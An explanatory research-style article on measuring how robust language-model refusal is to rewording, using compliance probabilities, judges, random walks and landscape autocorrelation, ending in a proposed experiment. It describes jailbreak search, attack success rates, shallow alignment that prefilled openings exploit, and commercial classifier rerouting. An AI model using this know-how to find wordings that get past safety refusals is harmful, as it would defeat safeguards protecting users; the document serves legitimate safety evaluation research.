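# The geometry of refusal across prompts and the depth of safety training

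## How refusal is trained and how prompts can be given a geometry

Refusal is when a language model declines to do what a user asks, usually because the request is harmful. Developers train most chat models to do this before release. The training covers a finite list of harmful requests, but a user can phrase any one of them in a practically unlimited number of ways. It is therefore unclear whether a model will refuse everything that resembles a request it was trained to refuse, or whether a small change of wording will be enough to get an answer. Researchers have begun to study this question geometrically, using regions, boundaries and distances among prompts. These terms need careful definition, because prompts have no natural distance between them and refusal is not always a yes-or-no matter.

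### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the user's text and any standing instructions from the developer), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Picking the token is called sampling, and it depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely ones more often. At temperatures above 0, the same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

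A base model, which has only learned to predict text, mostly does not refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models and their safety-trained versions. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions, while the safety-trained chat version produced none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

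Two kinds of training produce this difference, usually in combination. In supervised tuning, the developer collects prompts with model answers and adjusts the weights, the numbers that the model has learned, so that each answer becomes more probable token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

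where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to token $y_t$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. Refusal enters through the data: some of the prompts are harmful, and their target answers decline. Surprisingly few of these suffice. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which relies here on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, a training set with about 5% refusal examples is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

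Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns which answers people prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. With either method, if the evaluators prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, refusals become more probable.

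These methods don't determine how a model responds to wordings the developer left out of training. The 5% figure suggests that refusal generalises far beyond its training examples, but it doesn't show how evenly.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Refusals are often formulaic. The Llama chat model that Qi and colleagues tested began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Searching for such phrases takes little compute, but it misclassifies responses that apologise and then help. Researchers therefore often use a judge, a second language model that labels each response using a written rubric. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used three labels: refusal for declining or redirecting the user to safety, partial compliance for giving limited information with caveats, and compliance for answering directly.

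The middle label matters because counting partial answers as failures can greatly raise the reported failure rate. When Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, the judge labelled 83.1% of the responses as refusals, 10.9% as partial and 5.9% as compliant. Counting partial answers as failures gives a failure rate of about 17%, almost three times the rate for full compliance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a hard case. The model declined to name an injection dose a user asked for, then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged many responses of this type, including ones that discouraged drug use.

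Judges also disagree with each other. Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the responses both judged, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Disagreement between judges can easily account for small measured differences between two models or two wordings.

Most studies condense the labels into an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that the model gave harmful content. The ASR depends heavily on how many attempts each request gets. In *Furina*, Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026) drew eight responses per prompt and counted a success if any was unsafe. If a model complies with a prompt with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is $1-(1-p)^8$, which is 34% when $p$ is 5% and 57% when $p$ is 10%.

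### Distances between prompts

A prompt space is the set of all possible prompts together with a measure of the distance between any two of them. Because prompts are discrete, they can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and researchers have to choose how to measure distance.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, counted in characters, words or tokens. Larsen used a related string-similarity score to remove near-duplicates from the test set, keeping only the earlier of any two prompts that scored above 0.9. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the close pairs that a study of local geometry would compare.

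One can also count rewording steps. Wu and colleagues made five ordered versions of each request: the original, one with substituted words, one with reordered syntax, one that is heavily reformulated, and one that places the request in a longer context. The steps between versions are not equal in size.

The remaining common choice uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed by a model that tries to put texts with similar meanings close together. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the cosine distance is

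$$1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The same formula works for responses. Wu and colleagues use it to measure how much eight answers to one prompt differ in meaning.

These measures can disagree badly. Changing "stop" to "start" in "How do I stop a kitchen fire?" edits only one word but turns a sensible question into an alarming one. Translating the original question into Finnish changes almost every token but keeps the meaning. An embedding model that has learned both languages should place the translation close to the original. It is less reliable at separating the "stop" and "start" questions, since both are about kitchen fires and may have similar embeddings.

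So a claim that refusal covers a "broad region" is incomplete without a measure of distance between prompts. Harmless prompts can differ from harmful ones by a single word, so a model that refused everything within a few edits of a harmful request would also refuse many innocent questions, a fault known as over-refusal. The ideal refusal region is broad in meaning but quite irregular when distance is counted in edits.

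### Compliance probability and its three regions

Because responses vary from sample to sample, the natural quantity to plot over prompt space is a probability. Wu and colleagues define the compliance probability of a prompt $x$ as

$$\pi_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[C(Y)],$$

where $Y$ is a response sampled from the model and $C(Y)$ is 1 if the response complies and 0 if it refuses. In plain words, it is the fraction of responses that would comply if one sampled forever. Two thresholds, $\tau_-$ and $\tau_+$, then divide the prompts. Those with $\pi_\theta(x)\le\tau_-$ form the region of stable refusal and those with $\pi_\theta(x)\ge\tau_+$ the region of stable compliance. Between them lies the instability band, where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. The thresholds are conceptual, and a study has to pick its own.

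Larsen's data suggest that some prompts do fall in the band. Each of the 876 prompts went to four open models, with 7 to 12 billion weights each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws), giving 20 samples per model. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. Most prompts formed a cluster of stable refusals, with a smaller and more variable group beside it. Instability varied by topic. Of 112 prompts related to copyright, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 samples agreed, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Much of the band therefore seems to lie where the rule itself is unclear, rather than where the model applies a clear rule unreliably.

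Measurement also contributes to the instability. In the same Llama 3.1 8B test, labels changed for 32% of prompts under one judge and 27.3% under the other. Even at temperature 0, where the model should repeat itself exactly, labels changed for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to rounding in the graphics processors and noise in the judge. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. A prompt's compliance probability therefore depends on the temperature and the judge.

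Wu and colleagues give another argument for the band. As they reworded requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, the ASR of the model Qwen3-8B rose through 0.02, 0.04, 0.11, 0.56 and 0.77, without a single jump from bottom to top. This is limited evidence for a band, because an ASR of one half could come from requests that each succeed half the time, or from a set in which half the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Only the spread of labels on each prompt can separate these cases, and measuring it takes many samples. Even if a model refuses 20 times out of 20, a true compliance probability of up to about 14% is still consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level.

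### Two pictures of the region around a harmful request

In one picture, a harmful request lies well inside a refusal basin, a connected region of prompts that the model reliably refuses. A small rewording barely changes the compliance probability, for example from 0.01 to 0.02. Leaving the basin takes many such changes, and passing through the instability band on the way out gives some warning. In the rival picture, the request lies just inside a thin boundary. Changing a word or the layout can raise the compliance probability from near 0 to near 1, so a refusal of one wording is poor evidence that the model will refuse the next.

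To test these predictions, a researcher rewords a request by a known distance, checks that the new version is still a request for the same harmful thing, and measures the change in compliance probability. Without the check, a model would look fragile when it rightly answered a rewording that had become harmless. The researcher repeats this for many rewordings and calculates the average change at each distance, or the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between compliance probabilities a given number of steps apart.

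The pictures can be compatible. If nearly all small rewordings of a request stay in the basin but a rare one escapes, a random test would support the basin picture, while a determined search would find the boundary. The distance to the boundary also doesn't determine the width of the band, so a boundary can be far away and still abrupt.

### Activations, weights and the meanings of "deep"

Researchers can also change a model's activations or weights instead of its prompt. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for each token as the model processes text. Researchers can add a small vector to an activation and check whether the model still refuses. Vectors in some directions, known as refusal directions, have an especially strong effect. Researchers can change the weights through further training or by adding random noise. Because activations and weights are lists of numbers,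 a change to them can be arbitrarily small and has an ordinary length. However, a changed activation may not correspond to any prompt that someone could type.

This work bears on how "deep" safety training goes, which can mean at least three things. Semantic depth is how far refusal follows the meaning of a request across different wordings, formats and languages. Response depth is how many tokens into a response the training still changes what the model writes. Qi and colleagues call current alignment shallow in this sense because they find its effect concentrated in the first few output tokens. Weight depth is how much the weights can change before the model stops refusing. Training could be deep in one sense and shallow in another. For example, a model might refuse a request in forty languages yet continue a harmful answer once someone else has written the opening words.

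### Refusals that do not come from the model

In commercial systems, a refusal may also come from something other than the model itself. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, "separate AI systems that detect potential misuse" and stop the main model from responding. Flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a researcher's list of harmful requests is the kind of traffic the classifiers are meant to catch. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions still share one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable.

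A classifier's block and a model's own refusal are easy to confuse from outside. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes a block as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", which can arrive before any output or partway through. Anthropic's billing guide adds that the model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason, and that a separate category field identifies the classifier. If the programmer has turned on rerouting, a different model answers, and the service may send later requests in that conversation directly to the substitute for about an hour. The response names the model that wrote it, but a test that saves only the text won't record the change. In the consumer apps, rerouting is on by default. The checks there also cover files, memory and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable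 5*, so a block may have nothing to do with the wording of the prompt.

The safeguards can also change without any change to the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. OpenAI uses trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection as successive layers. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company considers higher risk, so two people could send the Astra model the same prompt and get different results.

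Even with the classifiers switched off, measured refusal depends on the system prompt. For its system card, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in seven languages without these extra production safeguards. Responses to harmful requests were harmless 94.67% of the time through the API without a system prompt, and 99.53% of the time with the claude.ai system prompt. Over-refusal also rose, from 0% to 0.34%. The weights were identical and only the surrounding text differed. Since that text is part of the prompt, the two tests sampled different parts of prompt space.

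Running an open model on one's own computer avoids the hidden classifiers and gives access to activations and weights. Larsen worked this way. But these models are usually much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and their refusals may have a different shape.

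## Measuring smoothness and ruggedness with random walks

A broad refusal basin and a thin boundary differ in how fast the compliance probability changes from one wording to the next. Evolutionary biologists developed measures to describe how an organism's fitness changes from one mutation to the next. These measures work for any collection of objects that someone can score and change step by step, including prompts.

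### Points, neighbours and heights

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured all possible genotypes as points in a landscape, where neighbours differ by a single mutation and the height at each point is the genotype's fitness. He drew the landscape as a contour map with hills and valleys, but admitted that a faithful version would need thousands of dimensions.

Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, give a small example using chains of four amino acids, with only two kinds of amino acid allowed at each place. This gives $2^4=16$ chains, each with four neighbours. They rank the chains from 1 to 16 at random, and three are local peaks, ranked above all four of their neighbours. With the full set of 20 amino acids, a chain of length $N$ has $19N$ neighbours.

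*Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) defines a landscape as a triplet $(S, V, f)$. For refusal, $S$ is the set of prompts, $V(s)$ is the set of prompts reachable from $s$ by one allowed rewording, and $f(s)$ is the compliance probability, so low ground is refusal and high ground is compliance. The choice of $V$ matters as much as the choice of model. A prompt has different neighbours if a step replaces one word than if it translates the whole prompt, and the landscape may have a different shape as well.

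Kauffman and Weinberger also built a family of artificial landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. Each point is a string of $N$ sites. Each site's contribution to the fitness comes from a table of random numbers and depends on its own state and the states of $K$ other sites. If $K=0$, the sites act independently and the landscape has a single peak, which they compare to Mount Fuji. If $K=N-1$, changing one site redraws every contribution, so the fitness values of neighbouring points are unrelated. Words in a prompt can interact in this way too. Replacing "stop" with "start" in a question about a kitchen fire changes the purpose of the rest of the question.

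### Autocorrelation along a walk

Nobody can score every prompt, so a researcher has to sample. One way is to start at some prompt, move to a randomly chosen neighbour, and repeat. The heights along the way form a series $f_0, f_1, f_2, \ldots$ Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference*, proposed to measure ruggedness by the autocorrelation of this series, which is the correlation between heights $k$ steps apart:

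$$\rho(k)=\frac{E[f_t f_{t+k}]-E[f_t]\,E[f_{t+k}]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_t)}.$$

Here $E$ is an average over all positions in the walk, and usually over many walks. If $\rho(1)$ is close to 1, a prompt's height is a good guide to its neighbours' heights, and the landscape is smooth. If $\rho(1)$ is close to 0, a prompt's height gives almost no information about its neighbours' heights, and the landscape is rugged.

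In many landscapes the correlation decays exponentially, so that $\rho(k)=\rho(1)^k$. A single number then describes the whole decay. This is the correlation length,

$$\tau=-\frac{1}{\ln\rho(1)},$$

the number of steps after which the correlation has fallen to $1/e$, or about 37%.

Weinberger checked the formula on the adjustable landscapes, with $N=96$. Changing one site redraws about $K+1$ of the 96 contributions, so $\rho(1)$ should be about $1-(K+1)/96$. The predicted correlation lengths for $K$ of 2, 8 and 48 are about 31, 10 and 1.4 steps. Random walks of 2,048 steps gave 25, 11 and 1.4. The two agree well except on the smoothest landscape ($K=2$), where Weinberger's approximations break down.

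The method has two conditions that studies of refusal could easily violate. One is that the choice of each step must not depend on the height. Someone looking for a jailbreak keeps the rewordings that get closer to one and drops the rest, so the path stays mostly on unusually high ground, and its autocorrelation depends on the search as much as on the landscape.

Weinberger also assumes that the heights along a walk have the same statistics wherever the walk starts, a property called statistical isotropy. Refusal probably lacks this property, because in Larsen's data most copyright prompts got inconsistent labels and none of the self-harm prompts did. A single correlation length for all harmful requests would average over very different regions, so it's safer to estimate one for each topic.

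The correlation length is measured in steps, so its value depends on the step size. If $\rho(1)$ is 0.90 when each step changes one word, it is roughly 0.81 on the same landscape when each step changes two words, and the correlation length drops from 9.5 small steps to 4.7 large ones. Correlation lengths from studies with different step rules therefore can't be compared directly.

### Two models with the same refusal rate

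A made-up example shows what autocorrelation adds to an ordinary refusal rate. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of the rewordings of a harmful request. To keep things simple, suppose also that every prompt gets either certain refusal or certain compliance. Along a random walk, let $a$ be the chance that one step turns refusal into compliance, and $b$ the chance that one step turns compliance back into refusal. In the long run, a share $a/(a+b)$ of the prompts gets compliance, and the autocorrelation is

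$$\rho(k)=(1-a-b)^k.$$

Suppose model A has $a=0.01$ and $b=0.09$, with compliance counted as 1 and refusal as 0. Model A complies with two successive prompts with probability $0.1\times 0.91=0.091$. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.01, leaves 0.081, and dividing by the variance, $0.1\times 0.9=0.09$, gives $\rho(1)=0.90$. For model B, with $a=0.08$ and $b=0.72$, the same calculation gives $\rho(1)=0.20$.

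| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts refused | 90% | 90% |
| $\rho(1)$ | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Correlation length | 9.5 steps | 0.6 steps |
| Average unbroken run of refusals | 100 steps | 12.5 steps |
| Average unbroken run of compliance | 11 steps | 1.4 steps |
| Chance of at least one compliance within ten steps of a refused prompt | 10% | 57% |

A benchmark that tests one random wording of the request would give both models an attack success rate of 10%. But a user who starts from a refused prompt and randomly rewords it ten times has about a 10% chance of getting an answer from model A, and more than a 50% chance from model B.

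Smooth refusal is not always safer. Once a user of model A finds a wording that gets past the refusal, most small variations of it also work, for about 11 steps on average. Model B's compliant prompts are scattered, so the next rewording will probably bring back the refusal. Developers might find model A's failures easier to fix because they are close together, but each one is also easier to reuse.

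The chance of escaping refusal in one step depends on the refusal rate as well as the autocorrelation. It is $a=(1-\rho(1))\,m$, where $m$ is the share of prompts the model complies with. A third model with the same $\rho(1)$ as model A but a refusal rate of 99% would have $a=0.001$, and ten random rewordings would succeed only about 1% of the time.

Real refusal is unlikely to follow this chain exactly. A prompt in the middle of a basin should be harder to move into compliance than one at the edge, even though the model refuses both. The correlation then doesn't decay as a pure exponential, so a length computed from $\rho(1)$ can be misleading. Plotting $\rho(k)$ for many values of $k$ avoids this problem.

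### Constant refusal

If a model refuses every prompt on the walk, all the heights are 0 and so is the variance. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the measure is undefined. This is awkward because the basin picture predicts unbroken refusal.

Researchers in software testing face the same problem. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, studied how automatically generated tests reach branches in the code of 23 web services. They ran 30 random walks of 1,000 steps on each service and scored how close each test came to triggering each branch. They excluded branches that no test had reached, because a constant score of 0 contains no useful information, and 2,008 branches that tests had reached but never triggered. Excluding the second group is sensible for their purpose, but in a study of refusal the same rule would remove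 every request that the model refuses under all rewordings, making refusal look more fragile than it is.

One remedy is to measure flatness separately. Landscape researchers call flat stretches neutral, because a step there changes the position but not the height. Sahin and colleagues compute a neutrality distance, which is the length of the longest flat stretch divided by the length of the walk. On their 7,029 remaining branches, the neutrality distance averaged 0.82 and the autocorrelation was 0.865. They point out that a landscape can be both neutral and rugged. For example, a model might refuse hundreds of rewordings in a row and then become erratic in one small region.

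Two landscapes can also have similar autocorrelation but very different amounts of flat ground. In *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking*, Iman, Wei and Ahn (2026) encoded the problem of choosing fingers for a piano passage in five ways and ran 50 walks of 5,000 points on each encoding. All five had $\rho(1)$ above 0.90. The encodings differed mainly in the share of steps that left the score almost unchanged, with a tolerance of 0.1% of the range of changes observed. That tolerance would be much too strict for refusal, because with 20 responses per prompt, the smallest nonzero difference between two measured compliance rates is 5 percentage points. The tolerance has to be based on the sampling noise instead.

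The other remedy is a graded height. On an open model, a researcher can compute the probability $p$ that the response begins with a refusal, and take the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds still change when this probability goes from 99.9% to 99.999%, although a sample of 20 responses would almost always show 20 refusals in both cases. They may therefore show that the model is drifting towards the edge of a basin before it complies with anything. But they can also fluctuate a lot where no user would notice a difference, and a response that opens with a refusal may still go on to comply. A study should therefore report both the graded score and the plain compliance rate.

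### One sample per prompt

Noise in the labels causes the opposite error, and makes a smooth landscape look rugged. Suppose a researcher draws one response from each prompt and records 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. Let $\pi$ be the prompt's true compliance probability. The random part of one label is independent of the random part of the next, so the covariance between neighbours doesn't change. The variance does, because it now includes the randomness of the labels. The measured autocorrelation is therefore the true one multiplied by

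$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)+E[\pi(1-\pi)]}.$$

For models A and B this factor is 1, since every $\pi$ was either 0 or 1. Another model might always refuse 80% of the prompts and comply half the time with the other 20%, so its overall compliance rate is again 10%. $\mathrm{Var}(\pi)$ is then 0.04 and $E[\pi(1-\pi)]$ is 0.05, so the factor is 0.44. If the true $\rho(1)$ is 0.90, the measured value is 0.40, and the correlation length appears to be 1.1 steps instead of 9.5.

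So a low autocorrelation from single samples could come from either a jagged landscape, where neighbouring prompts get consistent but different treatment, or a smooth one with a wide instability band.

Averaging $n$ responses per prompt divides the noise term by $n$, but this only partly corrects the correlation length. With 20 responses per prompt, the factor in the example rises to 0.94 and the measured $\rho(1)$ to 0.85, but the apparent correlation length is still only 6 steps. When $\rho(1)$ is close to 1, a small error in it produces a large error in the length.

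The bias is easy to correct. Sampling every prompt twice and correlating the two labels across prompts gives an estimate of the factor, and dividing the measured autocorrelation by this estimate recovers the true one. Alternatively, because the noise shrinks $\rho(1)$ and $\rho(2)$ by the same proportion, the measured ratio $\rho(2)/\rho(1)$ equals the true $\rho(1)$ under exponential decay. In the example, this ratio is $0.36/0.40=0.90$.

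### Evidence from ordinary task prompts

Researchers have applied these measures to prompts, but they measured accuracy on ordinary tasks rather than refusal. Both studies below use the distance between embeddings instead of counting steps. They take all pairs of prompts about a distance $d$ apart and calculate how similar their scores are.

Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, asked a Llama 3.2 model to find errors in short statements. The test set had 100 pairs of statements, one correct and one with an error, covering ten error types. A second copy of the model graded the answers. Hintze compared two collections of prompts. The enumerated collection had $2^{10}=1{,}024$ prompts built from one template, each telling the model to pay attention to a different subset of the ten error types. The diversified collection had 1,000 prompts from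 a search procedure that favours prompts far from the existing ones in embedding space.

The enumerated prompts gave a smooth landscape, in which correlation decayed steadily with distance. For the diversified prompts, the correlation was low for close pairs, highest near a cosine distance of 0.3, and lower again beyond that. This hump appeared for nearly all of the ten error types. Taken literally, it means that a slightly reworded prompt is a worse predictor of performance than a moderately different one.

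The hump may come from the way Hintze collected the prompts. A procedure that favours distant prompts leaves few close pairs, so the estimate at the shortest distances is probably based on little data. Sampling noise can't explain the hump, because it lowers the correlation by the same proportion at every distance.

Hintze then tested the landscapes with random walks. Each walk began at one of the 50 worst prompts in a collection and at each step moved to a random prompt within a set distance. Hintze ran 100 walks per starting prompt, used 50 distance limits, and recorded the best accuracy found along the way. In the enumerated collection, accuracy rose from 0.458 to 0.61 with steps no longer than 0.063. In the diversified collection, it stayed near 0.086 until the limit reached 0.4 to 0.5, then jumped to about 0.54. Hintze takes this to confirm that small changes can't escape the local peaks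 of a rugged landscape.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The walks could only move between prompts already in the collection, and no two diversified prompts were closer than 0.102. With a limit below that, a walk could not move, so it ended where it began, at one of the worst prompts. This would happen even on a perfectly smooth landscape. Somewhat higher limits may still leave many prompts with few or no neighbours. Raising the limit also lets a walk reach more prompts, and the best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. Separating these effects from ruggedness would require the number of reachable prompts at each limit, or new prompts written to fill the gaps. The jump also comes at a distance of 0.4 to 0.5, larger than the 0.3 at which the correlation peaks.

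The same model on the same task can look smooth or rugged depending on which prompts the researcher collects. The enumerated prompts all lie within 0.385 of each other, while some diversified ones are 1.225 apart. Results should be smoother in a refusal study that uses variants of one template than in one that uses very different phrasings.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe another way the collection of prompts can distort the measurement. They were developing automatic methods for improving prompts, and each method produced its own cluster of similar prompts. Suppose every prompt in one cluster has an accuracy of 0.8 and every prompt in an equally large cluster has 0.6. The overall mean is 0.7, so any pair with one prompt from each cluster has one score above the mean and one below it. The estimated correlation at the distance between the clusters is therefore $-1$,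 even though accuracy is constant within each cluster. Harmful prompts are likely to cluster in the same way, for example into direct questions and fictional stories, each with its own refusal rate.

Zhu and colleagues therefore used the semivariogram, a measure from geology and other spatial sciences. It is half the average squared difference between the scores of two prompts a distance $d$ apart:

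$$\gamma(d)=\frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_d}(f_i-f_j)^2,$$

where $P_d$ is the set of such pairs. On a smooth landscape $\gamma$ starts low and rises slowly as the prompts get further apart. On a rugged one it rises quickly and levels off. Zhu and colleagues fitted the curve $c_0+c_1(1-e^{-d/a})$. The constant $c_0$, called the nugget, is the difference that remains between prompts at almost no distance, and they interpret it as measurement noise. The range $a$ plays the part of the correlation length. At $d=a$ the implied correlation, $e^{-d/a}$, is down to 37%.

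They fitted this curve for three tasks, using the accuracy of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 with each prompt:

| Task | Prompts | Range $a$ | Implied correlation at distance 0.1 | At distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Operating apps as an agent | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling financial entities | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The labelling task is much smoother than the others. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because a rule that clears up one confusion between labels often helps with related labels. Ruggedness differs nearly fourfold between tasks for a single model, which is a reason to expect that it also differs between topics of harmful request.

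The semivariogram needs no overall mean, but it only partly solves the cluster problem because the gap between clusters still enters the squared differences. In the example above, $\gamma$ at the distance between the clusters is 0.02, twice the overall variance. The formula for the fitted curve can't produce a negative correlation. The analysis also included only prompts that had ranked among the best in some round of optimisation, which violates Weinberger's condition that sampling must not depend on height.

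The nugget absorbs both noise and any real change that happens over distances shorter than those between the closest pairs in the data. This is a particular concern for refusal, which a single-word edit may flip. If the data has no pairs that close, the flip will be indistinguishable from noise in the fitted curve. A study of thin boundaries therefore needs many pairs of nearly identical prompts.

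Hintze proposes that the shape of a landscape predicts which search strategy will work on it. The tests by Zhu and colleagues count against this. Their formula and app tasks were about equally rugged, but a different strategy worked best on each, which they attribute to the kinds of errors the model made.

### A walk for refusal

No published study appears to have measured the autocorrelation of refusal along a random walk. The closest work is *Manifold of Failure* (2026), which maps the safety of three models over a grid of prompt features but doesn't walk from neighbour to neighbour. The experiment is feasible with existing tools, and the problems above largely determine its design.

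The simplest step rule uses a fixed list of small edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym, reordering two clauses or changing the punctuation. At each step the software picks one at random, regardless of how the model responded. Every edit should have a reverse, or the prompts may keep getting longer. Using another language model to paraphrase is more convenient but riskier, because it may pull every prompt towards its own style, soften a harmful request or refuse to reword it. Whatever the rule, the researcher should record the size of each step in both edits and embedding distance, so that others can compare their results.

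After each edit, a judge decides whether the new prompt still asks for the same harmful thing. The judge should compare the new prompt with the original request, not just the previous prompt, because small shifts in meaning can add up over many steps. It shouldn't see the model's response. If the prompt fails the check, the software draws a different edit, because recording the old prompt again would inflate the autocorrelation.

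Rejecting a step for this reason is legitimate because it limits the set of prompts without using their height. But a lenient judge accepts harmless prompts, which makes refusal look more fragile than it is. A strict judge may reject odd but still harmful wordings, and if refusal fails on those, it will look more robust than it is. People should therefore label a sample of both the accepted and the rejected prompts.

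**Walks and samples.** Studies of artificial landscapes can use many walks. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) used 20,000 walks of 35 steps for each setting, and *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) suggests about 1,000 walks. Scoring a prompt takes much more work because it requires several responses and a judge. A reasonable plan might be ten walks of 50 steps for each of 100 harmful requests, or 50,000 prompts. Five responses per prompt would be enough to estimate the noise in the autocorrelation and correct for it, but not to measure the width of the instability band. For that, a random subset of perhaps 1,000 prompts should get another 100 responses each, which brings the total to 350,000 responses per model.

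The researcher should calculate the mean compliance rate separately for each request, using all ten of its walks. Suppose a model always refuses half of the requests and always complies with the other half. Pooling the requests around one overall mean would give $\rho(1) = 1$, even though compliance never varies within a walk. The pooled figure would reflect differences between requests rather than the effect of wording.

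Each walk starts from a plainly worded request that the model probably refuses, so we can also measure the average compliance rate after $k$ steps. For the two-state models, this rate is $0.1\,(1-\rho(1)^k)$. Model A reaches 4% after five steps, while model B reaches 8% after one step and is practically at its long-run level of 10% after five. The curve is still meaningful for a model that never complies, because it is then flat at zero. Like any random test, it will usually miss a rare neighbour that breaks the refusal.

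As a control, the experiment should apply the same edits to harmless requests with similar vocabulary, for example by pairing requests to cause a poisoning with questions about preventing one. If the edits make the model refuse harmless requests about as often as they make it comply with harmful ones, they are probably confusing it in general, and the result is weak evidence about safety training in particular. A model with robust refusal should keep answering along the harmless walks and keep refusing along the harmful ones. Its compliance rate would then barely vary along either kind of walk, so both need the graded log-odds score. The harmless walks also show whether a model's refusal is smooth only because it refuses all nearby prompts, including harmless ones.

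## What small rewordings do to refusal

Nobody has yet tracked refusal while changing a prompt one small edit at a time, but several researchers have reworded requests and counted how often the model stops refusing. Their counts mean little without a baseline, because a model can also stop refusing when the wording stays the same.

### Variation with the wording held fixed

Larsen's repeated tests of four open models, in which up to 28% of prompts received more than one label, provide such a baseline. To summarise a single prompt, Larsen uses a stability index, which is the share of responses that carry the most common label:

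$$\mathrm{SSI}(x)=\frac{\max_c n_c}{N}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$, out of $N=20$. A prompt that gets 20 refusals has an index of 1. One request for copyrighted text got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 0.55. Computed separately for each temperature, the average index falls from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1.

A single response doesn't always show how a model usually responds to a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority label for its prompt 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. A study that tries each wording once with this model at temperature 1 would mislabel about one prompt in ten.

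Some of the variation comes from the labels. Across the four models, labels changed for an average of 24.9% of prompts. This falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. The judge also sometimes labels identical text inconsistently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B produced the same text five times for 154 of the prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for only 1 of 643 such prompts.

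The modest agreement between Larsen's two judges (a kappa of 0.62) partly reflects a difference in strictness. In 1,580 cases the Llama judge labeled a response a refusal and the Claude judge labeled it a partial answer, while the reverse happened 197 times. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts whose labels changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Much of the instability therefore doesn't depend on the choice of judge, although this filter may also remove responses that really are borderline.

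The style of a refusal can also affect an automatic judge's rating. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that rates text as safe or unsafe, on refusals with the same meaning but different wording. The average safety score was above 0.95 for every wording, but in the worst case, replacing one polite refusal with another changed the score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. So if rewording a request changes only the tone of the model's refusal, an automatic judge may occasionally record a change in safety.

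The baseline also depends on the topic. The stability index averages 0.568 for copyright requests and 0.990 for self-harm requests, so a change from refusal to compliance after one rewording is weak evidence of a thin boundary for copyright requests and much stronger evidence for self-harm requests.

### Twenty-five rewordings of each refused request

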